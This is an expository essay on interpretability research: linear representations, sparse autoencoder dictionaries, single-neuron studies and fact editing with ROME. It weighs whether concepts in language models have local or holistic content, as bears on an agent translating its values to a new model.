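Part of the steering claim follows from the formula for log-odds, even though the claim seems to describe what the holist denies, a concept that has the same effect whatever else the model represents. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")). Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes them by v · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), whatever the text x. Any vector that has an effect at this layer, even a random one, therefore gets the top locality score of 1 when the effect is measured on log-odds.

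The experiment also shows that one vector moves many gendered pairs together without changing other concepts. The lack of effect on other concepts is less impressive than it looks, because LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions are typically within about one degree of a right angle. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. The formula gives no guarantee for shifts in earlier layers, because the rest of the network can combine them with other concepts.

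Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. It should also state whether the model only forms the representation or also uses it. Neither kind of claim addresses the holist's question of how much the representation's effect varies with context.

Linearity may also be partly a by-product of next-word prediction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linearity from the way models learn the probabilities of words in different contexts, and finds that it isn't specific to one architecture. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, either all models with the same predictions have a given linear property or none do. If linearity does arise this way, finding a direction for a concept is weak evidence about how that concept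 interacts with others.

### Days of the week

Some concepts don't have a single direction. Lee and colleagues list several language models that place numbers along a spiral. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear form for the relation between a country and its capital but not for the one between a company and its chief executive. Linear forms tended to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training text.

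The best-studied exception is a circular feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and the months around another. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are not independent, and both are nonzero at most points.

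Circles suit calendar arithmetic because Monday follows Sunday. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use the circles for sums such as two days after Monday. Adding the same vector to each day doesn't move every day forward. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, the vector that leads from Monday to Tuesday takes Friday to a point closest to Thursday.

As with rain in the garden, locality here depends on what you measure. Changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" in the question makes the answer one day later, however many days the question adds, so the locality of the change is 1 if you measure how far the answer moves. The result is different if you measure the probability of the answer "Wednesday" for a model that always gets the sum right. The same change raises that probability by 100 percentage points if the question adds one day, lowers it by 100 if the question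 adds two, and otherwise has no effect. If the question is equally likely to add any number of days from zero to six, these effects cancel and the locality is 0. An agent that compared only the probabilities of single words would miss that the change always makes the answer one day later.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested three models and found that they represent the days of the week as seven separate states. Researchers had assumed that points between two days on the circle also meant something, such as late on Monday. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving an early-layer activation round the circle at constant speed changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as a phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving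 the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the model's predicted departure time for a train, but moving it off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed that time by one or two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also took thousands of web page excerpts that ended in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the context shifted all seven points together but did not rotate them around the circle. So the internal pattern for Tuesday varies with the context, as the pattern for coffee did in Smolensky's network, but the arrangement of the days relative to one another stays the same. This is consistent with the concept having fairly local content, although the test compared activations, not predictions.

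### How a sparse autoencoder works

Park and colleagues chose their concepts in advance. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features without doing that. The procedure is:

1. Run a lot of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) gives a vector x of d numbers.
2. Multiply x by an encoder matrix E with m rows, where m is much larger than d. Each row measures how far x points in one direction.
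3. Set the negative results to zero. This gives the code f = ReLU(Ex), which has one activation for each of the m features in the dictionary.
4. Multiply f by a decoder matrix D. This adds up the columns of D, each weighted by its feature's activation, to give a reconstruction of x.
5. Adjust E and D to reduce the loss, summed over all the recorded vectors:

loss = Σ ( ‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₀ )

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the features with nonzero activation, and here λ is a fixed penalty for each. A count has no useful gradient, so researchers use a smoother penalty or keep only the k largest activations. One typical choice is k = 32 and m = 64d. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this gives a dictionary of 262,144 features, at most 32 of which are active on any one token.

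The sparsity penalty is essential because reconstruction alone doesn't determine the dictionary. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that if you mix the columns of the dictionary with any invertible matrix and unmix the code with its inverse, the reconstruction stays exactly the same. Penalizing each feature separately removes this freedom, except that the features can still be reordered and their signs flipped. A preference for fewer active features thus selects the dictionary in the same way that a preference for fewer arrows selected rain over "odd" in the garden example.

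In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Increasing its activation steered the model's answers towards the bridge. More recent dictionaries allow for shapes like the weekday circle. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports autoencoders in which one feature can span several dimensions. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5, five dimensions captured most of these features well, and allowing for multidimensional features also improved the reconstructions.

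### Splitting, absorption and the search for basic units

When Templeton and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from about 1 million features to 4 million and then 34 million, one feature for San Francisco became two and then eleven. This feature splitting suggests that dictionary features are not a model's basic concepts. If they were, a larger dictionary should add concepts that a smaller one had missed without changing the others.

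The loss function helps to explain this. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with those six features uses two of them to describe a red circle, which incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one, which incurs a penalty of λ, and reconstructs everything just as well. If there is room for nine features, training therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though the model itself uses six. The larger dictionary is also worse at handling new combinations. If no green triangle appeared in the training text, it may have no feature for one, while the smaller dictionary can combine its features for green and triangle.

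Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a less obvious failure when they looked for features that track the first letter of a word. One feature appeared to respond to words starting with S but did not respond to "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter. This again lowers the sparsity penalty, since one feature that combines "starts with S" and "short" adds λ instead of the 2λ that two separate features would add. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve the problem.

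Absorption could be more harmful to value translation than splitting. An agent could still recover the concept of San Francisco by matching it to all eleven of the city's features. But if the agent matched "starts with S" to the feature that seems to represent it, it would be wrong about certain words, and it could not detect the error from the examples that most strongly activate the feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is a right size for a dictionary. They moved features from large dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Others could replace features that the smaller one already had. They then trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many were not basic, because they could be broken down into more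 general ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the purpose.

Common quality scores don't establish which features are real either. In one method, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it, and is then tested on whether the description helps it tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. The trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, especially for larger models. When each word was instead given a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell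 almost to chance.

A random network still gives the same word a similar pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word and a language model can describe it. Heap and colleagues did find that features at later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, while in random ones they stayed tied to one word or a few. But random networks are useless at predicting text, so a feature can be easy to describe without having useful predictive content. These scores are therefore not evidence for or against the holist.

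### Duede on global representation

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) defends something close to the holist's conclusion. A scientist can interpret each coefficient of a linear regression as being about some part of the world, but Duede finds no good reason to think the parts of a deep network can be interpreted this way. If every unit helps to represent everything, only the whole network represents any one thing. Changing a single weight changes the representation everywhere, much as changing a signal at one moment changes its whole Fourier transform (the frequencies that make it up). In a 2025 revision, Duede concludes that the capacity of these models to represent is "largely global, rather than decomposable into stable, local subrepresentations".

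The Fourier transform shows how something can be spread out and still separable. A click in a recording contributes to every frequency, but its contribution is just added to those of the other sounds, so subtracting it leaves the rest of the recording unchanged.

The same is true of a concept in a network. The layers of a language model communicate through a shared vector, which each layer reads and adds to. Suppose that in a model like LLaMA-2, only one of the 4,096 numbers in that vector records whether a heater is on. You can rotate the whole space at random and adjust the weights that read and write the vector to compensate. The record is now spread over all 4,096 numbers, each with a weight of around 1/64, but the model's output is the same for every input. Changing the record to "on" inside the model also has the same effect as before in every context. The rotation changes how widely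 the model stores the concept but not the concept's predictive content, so wide storage can't be evidence that the content is holistic. Yao and colleagues state the general rule that a quantity which changes under such a rewriting is a property of the chosen parameters, not of the model.

A simpler argument also suggests that features are spread across many neurons. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if later layers must read each feature linearly. A network that uses much of this capacity has more features than neurons, so it can't give each feature its own neuron.

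A concept can also have its own direction without having local predictive content. If the bottom switch of the staircase light has its own direction, it can pass both the probe test and the steering test for a linear feature, even though its effect on the light depends entirely on the top switch.

Duede's claim is about what scientists may assume about deep networks in general, so a few well-understood networks such as Othello-GPT don't refute it. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, adds that probes and interventions may show that a network uses some information without giving people a representation they can reason with. That is a fair point about science, but an agent translating its values mainly needs to know what information its new model uses and to what effect.

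### Smith on the strong feature hypothesis

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent some or many features as directions. The strong form holds that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. The strong form and this assumption together imply that a long enough list of features would completely describe a model, which Smith doubts.

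Some doubts are about what counts as one concept. If "dog" is a simple concept, it isn't clear whether "greyhound" is another one or a variation on it. Others are closer to the holist's objection. A program that repeats an instruction ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. A network could store this counter in a direction of its own, but you can't predict anything from a 3 in the counter until you know what the program is repeating. Smith concludes, following Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that marked nouns as singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but the examples that activated these features most strongly across all text suggested something more specific.

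The counter shows that some features can have holistic content, but it is a poor model for most of what people value because it represents a stage in a calculation. A model can learn about something in the world, such as a room's temperature, from several kinds of observation. The noun features are more worrying because they suggest that a match an agent has checked in one kind of text could fail in another.

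Smith's other argument is that a system can contain knowledge without representing it explicitly. AlphaZero, a chess program, may rank one move above another because of a long search through possible continuations, and nothing in the system may record why the move is better. A network could similarly follow the rule for moving knights through a collection of heuristics, with no feature for the rule. An agent that valued something of this kind would find no feature direction to match it, even with a larger dictionary. This doesn't make the content holistic, because the rule affects predictions about knights and leaves most others unchanged, even if it has no location in the network.

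### Whether the choice of dictionary changes the content

Training a new dictionary changes how a model's activations are described, but the activations stay the same, and so does the effect of any given change to them. The lack of a single correct dictionary is therefore weaker support for holism than it seems, even though which features exist appears to depend on a choice about the whole. In Smith's example, changing a red circle to a blue one swaps one colour feature for another under the six-feature dictionary, and one combined feature for another under the nine-feature one. The activations and the model's predictions change in the same way under both.

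Dictionaries therefore differ mostly in how finely they divide concepts, which is a kind of vagueness. People can disagree about whether San Francisco is one concept or eleven without disagreeing about what any sentence about the city predicts. Tests of whether redness has local content could still support the holist, but their results wouldn't depend on which dictionary was used.

Absorption is more like holism, because what one feature responds to depends on which others are in the dictionary. The feature for words starting with S doesn't respond to "short" only because "short" has its own feature. But this dependence is between entries in the dictionary, not between concepts in the model, since a linear probe for the first letter can still classify "short" correctly from the same activations.

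A holist can reply that if the model has no preferred units, something outside it must determine which change counts as a change of colour. In value translation, the old concept's predictions, which the agent already has, provide that standard. The agent can look for any combination of new features that reproduces them, as it could with a natural latent. Searching combinations takes longer, since a dictionary of 262,144 features has about 34 billion pairs and some concepts will need more than two features.

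Vagueness is still dangerous for an agent that maximises a utility function. Suppose the agent values the welfare of dogs, and its new dictionary has a feature that responds to nearly every dog the agent meets. If a separate greyhound feature has absorbed "dog", an agent that relied on the general feature would give greyhounds' welfare no weight. The agent could find the mistake by training a probe on animals that its old model classed as dogs, including rare breeds, and looking for cases where the probe and the feature give different results.

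## What single neurons do in large models

Single neurons looked unreadable because many of them responded to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to dictionaries of directions. Superposition seemed to explain these mixed responses and implied that the meaningful units were directions across many neurons.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying single neurons and found them much easier to interpret than expected. This finding can't refute holism by itself, since where a network stores a concept doesn't determine how much the concept's effects depend on other concepts. But an experimenter can switch a neuron off or turn it up in thousands of contexts and see whether its effect stays the same.

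### How a neuron reads and writes

The neurons in these studies belong to a language model's MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron). These layers process each token separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. In most recent models, an MLP neuron takes two readings of the shared vector x, along learned directions g and u, and multiplies them:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

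SiLU is similar to ReLU but smooth. Its output is near zero when its input is well below zero, and close to its input when the input is well above zero. The first reading therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second reading sets the size and sign of the activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by its activation and adds the result to the shared vector. A negative activation subtracts w, which can mean something quite different from adding it, so researchers often describe the two signs separately, as the neuron's two poles.

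The gate makes a neuron's response depend on context in a fairly simple way. Suppose the gate is open by a fixed amount on 3% of tokens and shut on the rest. Raising the second reading then changes the activation by the same amount on those 3% and has no effect elsewhere. The effect's locality score, measured as it was for the garden, is 0.03 across all text but 1 across the tokens where the gate is open. A holist would be right that the second reading has no fixed effect on the activation, but knowing the state of the gate is enough to work out the effect.

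Neurons are also less arbitrary units than the features in a dictionary. The rotation that leaves a model's output unchanged can be applied to the shared vector but not to the activations in an MLP layer, because the layer gates each neuron separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think this explains why neurons did badly in earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders. Those comparisons used the layer's output, which is the sum of all the neurons' contributions. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead and explained the same behaviour with about a hundredth as many units.

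### Two hundred neurons for a verb

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. "The parents" should continue with "are", and "The parent" with "is". Harder examples put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The score for each sentence is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one.

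Arora and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to this score and kept the largest contributors. They then set all the other neurons to their average activations and checked that the preference for the right verb survived. They also did the reverse, averaging out the chosen neurons to check that the preference disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200 the results of both checks were nearly perfect. (A neuron counts again for each position in the sentence where it matters.)

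A neuron fixed at its average carries no information about the particular sentence. The chosen neurons therefore had nearly their full effect without sentence-specific information from the other 458,000 or so, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything depends on everything. But the 200 chosen neurons could still depend heavily on one another. The sentences also followed only four templates, and other concepts have many more ways to interfere in ordinary text.

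A second experiment tested the chat version of the model on reasoning questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method picked out 257 neurons for this question, and the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for Dallas and one for naming a capital. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by factors between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

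A model with separable concepts should behave this way, because changing the state left the request for a capital intact. But this result comes from a single question, with neurons chosen by hand and a factor chosen for each group. Better evidence comes from one neuron in layer 23, whose automatic description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation from zero to twice the normal level on 50 questions about different cities. On most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

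Here the experimenters did repeat one alteration while varying other concepts. The neuron's effect carried over from state to state, although not to every question. But all 50 questions had the same form, so they don't show what the neuron does when someone asks about a country's capital or a state's largest river.

### Cammarata's case for one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, makes the boldest argument for neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made superposition influential. The essay argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread its best-known examples.

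Most of them came from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the most famous was the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with architectural improvements that later networks use to help their deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

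Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks used coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition caused the mixtures, the small networks should instead have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. I think this is the most persuasive part of the essay, because the rival explanations predict different things about small networks.

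The 2020 paper also showed a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. The researchers who found it thought the network was storing the car feature in an unusual combination of neurons that later neurons would read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

Single neurons in later image models can respond to seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions two neurons from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a classifier that came after InceptionV1. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials, but the birds have no obvious connection to either.

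Cammarata's evidence for language models is an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata estimates that roughly nine in ten neuron poles mainly do one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related things, and the remaining 2% to 4% are unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, which used weaker tools on an older model, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

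Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one feature comes to detect related features during training, and then features related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these features were unrelated.

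That explains why the neuron responds to both, but their shared history doesn't mean they predict the same things. "Do it yourself" makes drills and shelves more likely to come up, while the letters "iy" are mainly evidence about spelling. An agent that valued home improvement would need to distinguish the two.

The 90% figure is also imprecise, as Cammarata says, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before you ignore it and on what you count as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

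Even knowing exactly how many neurons have a single function wouldn't settle the question about holism. A neuron that fired when it was raining or the sprinkler was on, but not both, would clearly have a single function, yet its effect on the model's barometer prediction would still reverse whenever the sprinkler came on.

### Other ways of counting a neuron's jobs

Researchers who draw finer distinctions between a neuron's effects find that it has more functions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, hold that most neurons are polysemantic, and they split each one into "vocabulary channels". They start from a neuron's weight vector and search nearby for directions that strongly affect a few words and barely affect the rest. Each time they find one, they mask its main words and search again.

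They did this for 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test a channel, they asked a language model to write texts that matched the channel's description and texts that didn't, then checked whether the matching texts activated the neuron more. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Removing one channel from the weights weakened the neuron's response to texts matching that channel's description and preserved its response to others.

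Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, also report hidden polysemanticity. They sort a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings, then revise each group's description by checking it against the neuron's behaviour.

These results are closer to Cammarata's than they sound, because Cammarata's estimate excludes small related offshoots that the other two methods are designed to detect. For value translation, the successful removals matter more than the number of functions per neuron. If one of a neuron's functions can be removed while the others keep working, a neuron with five functions is nearly as useful as five neurons with one function each.

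### Strong activations and what they do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested more of this experimentally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. This model also has one shared expert that processes every token.

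For each token, researchers kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If a model typically gave the right token a probability of 1 in 8, a rise of that size would lower it to about 1 in 8.5. Most neurons therefore contribute little to most predictions, so there are fewer things that any one neuron's effect could depend on. However, the 2.9% is an average and could hide large errors on a few rare tokens.

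Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron's strong activations and which later ones used its output. They grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

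This evidence comes closest to the holist's question of any about neurons. A neuron's mode describes its role among other neurons, so if a neuron has only a few modes, context changes that role in only a few ways. But the evidence doesn't show how much the neuron's effect varies within a mode.

They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to do three things:

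- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of a removed neuron recovered 73% of the restorable damage to the model's predictions.
- It wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

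The 95% is easier to reach than the 73%, because random text rarely resembles what makes a particular neuron fire, so a vague description is often enough. To reach the 73%, the simulation has to be right about where the neuron fires and how strongly, and the score measures the effect on the model's own predictions. Someone who knew only the description could therefore reproduce most of what the neuron did on the texts tested.

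In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) worries mainly about how far that extends to other texts. An explanation of a model is useful if it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters a great deal which documents Goodfire used. The critic asks for tests on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The critic also proposes, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

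The criticism is especially serious for value translation, because an agent that acts on its values will bring about situations that were rare or absent in its training data. If a neuron has a second mode that appears only in such situations, a description based on ordinary text will miss it, as a description of the Colorado neuron might miss tornadoes. testingthewaters gives no results showing that the descriptions fail on unusual text, so for now this is a gap in the evidence.

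### How many neurons a prediction needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November by another pseudonymous source, inneratom-ai (2026), is the most detailed reply. Goodfire's 92.2% figure comes from a single model, so this study tested 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token if loss was to rise by no more than 2.9%. Six of the models were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every token goes through every neuron.

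In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. It rose with size in every dense family:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
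| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also recounted the neurons kept in the model that Goodfire used, this time including the shared expert, which Goodfire had left untouched. Under Goodfire's rule, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

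I think this seriously weakens the idea that someone could read a large model's prediction from a few neurons, but it gives less support to holism. If a building had 286,000 small heaters, you would need to know about nearly all of them to predict its temperature exactly, yet each could add the same amount of heat whatever the others did. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain the choice between "is" and "are" because they were explaining one distinction, not everything that affects the next token.

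Having so many neurons does make it harder to rule out interactions. A set of 14,000 neurons contains about 98 million pairs, and a set of 286,000 contains about 41 billion. Nobody can test every pair to see whether one neuron changes the other's effect, so experimenters have to rely on samples or on some knowledge of the model's structure.

inneratom-ai also questions how selective expert neurons really are. Suppose that a router sends only legal text to one expert. Every neuron in that expert will then appear to specialise in law, including any that would respond just as strongly to recipes. In two mixture-of-experts models, the study replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar points, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The study had not yet run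 this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

Other work links routing to readable neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) found that expert neurons are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. But routing can't explain Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router. inneratom-ai plans to test that estimate separately by labelling neurons.

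It may not matter much to an agent whether the neuron or the router does the selecting, since both are part of the model. The agent would have to treat the router, like the gate, as another condition on when the neuron has any effect.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this work examines what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of a fellowship at Anthropic, examines neurons' outputs instead. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector, so if that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would have to add both together. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons can therefore fire on a confusing range of inputs and still have simple outputs.

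Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. An agent looking for a counterpart to an old concept could use this, because it wouldn't need a new translation for every layer. A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describes a neuron as a steering vector with a gate that depends on context. When neurons were chosen by what they respond to and what they output, they steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

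Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that models use something like superposition in the shared vector but not in the neurons. This could explain why dictionaries of overlapping directions work even though single neurons are so readable. Space is short in the shared vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and about 459,000 neurons writing to it, or 112 for each number. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

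This expectation is based partly on toy models and applies to networks that are using most of their capacity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is also cautious about the standard view, noting that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

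### The "John" neuron

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows that a neuron's output can be readable and still leave much unclear about the neuron's role. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the name traditionally given to the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically generated description of what makes this neuron fire does not mention John.

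Judged by its output, the neuron has one clear function. Its effect is probably also very consistent across texts, because only three layers come after it. A vector added at the end of the model has the same effect on log-odds in every text, as the gender vector did in LLaMA-2. A high locality score is therefore easy to get here and is weak evidence about the concepts behind the word.

Suppose that an agent's utility function mentions John the Evangelist, and the agent looks in its new model for something with the same predictive content. The neuron predicts that the next word is "John" whether the text is about the evangelist or the program. But the old concept also supported many other predictions, such as that he wrote in Greek and never used a computer, while the concept of the program supports different ones, such as that it runs on a laptop and that security testers use it. Predicting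 the word "John" doesn't support any of these, so an agent that matched concepts by this neuron's output would confuse the evangelist with the program.

To tell them apart, the agent would need to find other neurons, perhaps some for scripture and some for hacking tools, and learn what they predict in combination. The holist expects that search to grow until it covers the whole model. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts gives some reason to expect a smaller search. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The agent would at least be searching among neurons it could interpret, although it would still have to establish how many of them the concept requires and whether their effects simply add up.

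## Changing one fact or concept and tracking what else changes

An agent that has found the neurons for a concept can alter the concept and see which predictions change. If the concept has approximately local content, the change should spread to a limited and predictable set of other beliefs. Researchers first ran experiments like this on language models because facts go out of date and retraining a large model to correct one is expensive.

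### Rewriting one fact in the weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran the model three times on each fact:

1. They ran it normally and recorded its internal states.
2. They added random noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the answer.
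3. They added the noise again, but restored one internal state from the normal run.

If restoring a state brings back the answer, that state carries information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers contributed far more to this recovery than attention layers did.

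Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites the output weights W of one MLP layer. The subject's name produces a pattern of neuron activations k, and the layer adds Wk to the shared vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "The Space Needle is a". It then adjusts the weights so that k produces v:

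W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C describes how the activations vary across ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other patterns small. For any other pattern q, the layer's output changes by v − Wk multiplied by

(kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This ratio is 1 for the Space Needle itself and close to 0 for a subject whose pattern has little in common with the Space Needle's. The edit therefore also affects subjects that the layer represents similarly, whether or not they are logically related to the Space Needle.

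On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 99.9% of ROME's edits made the new answer more likely than the old one, and 99.1% did so for reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer remained more likely in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training, here on the new fact) taught the fact equally well, but the figure for similar subjects dropped to 10.3%. In one example, the new fact for GPT-2 XL was that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the ROME edit, the model's text credited Curie with the first vaccine and still described Robert Millikan as an astronomer. After edits with two other methods, the text described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

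A single fact looks separable from its neighbours in these tests, but ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is doesn't change its answer about which landmark Seattle is known for. Changing the second answer takes another edit.

### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as evidence that the layer they edited stores the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured how much restoring a layer's states recovered the answer and how well ROME could rewrite the fact at that layer. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the two measures had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13).

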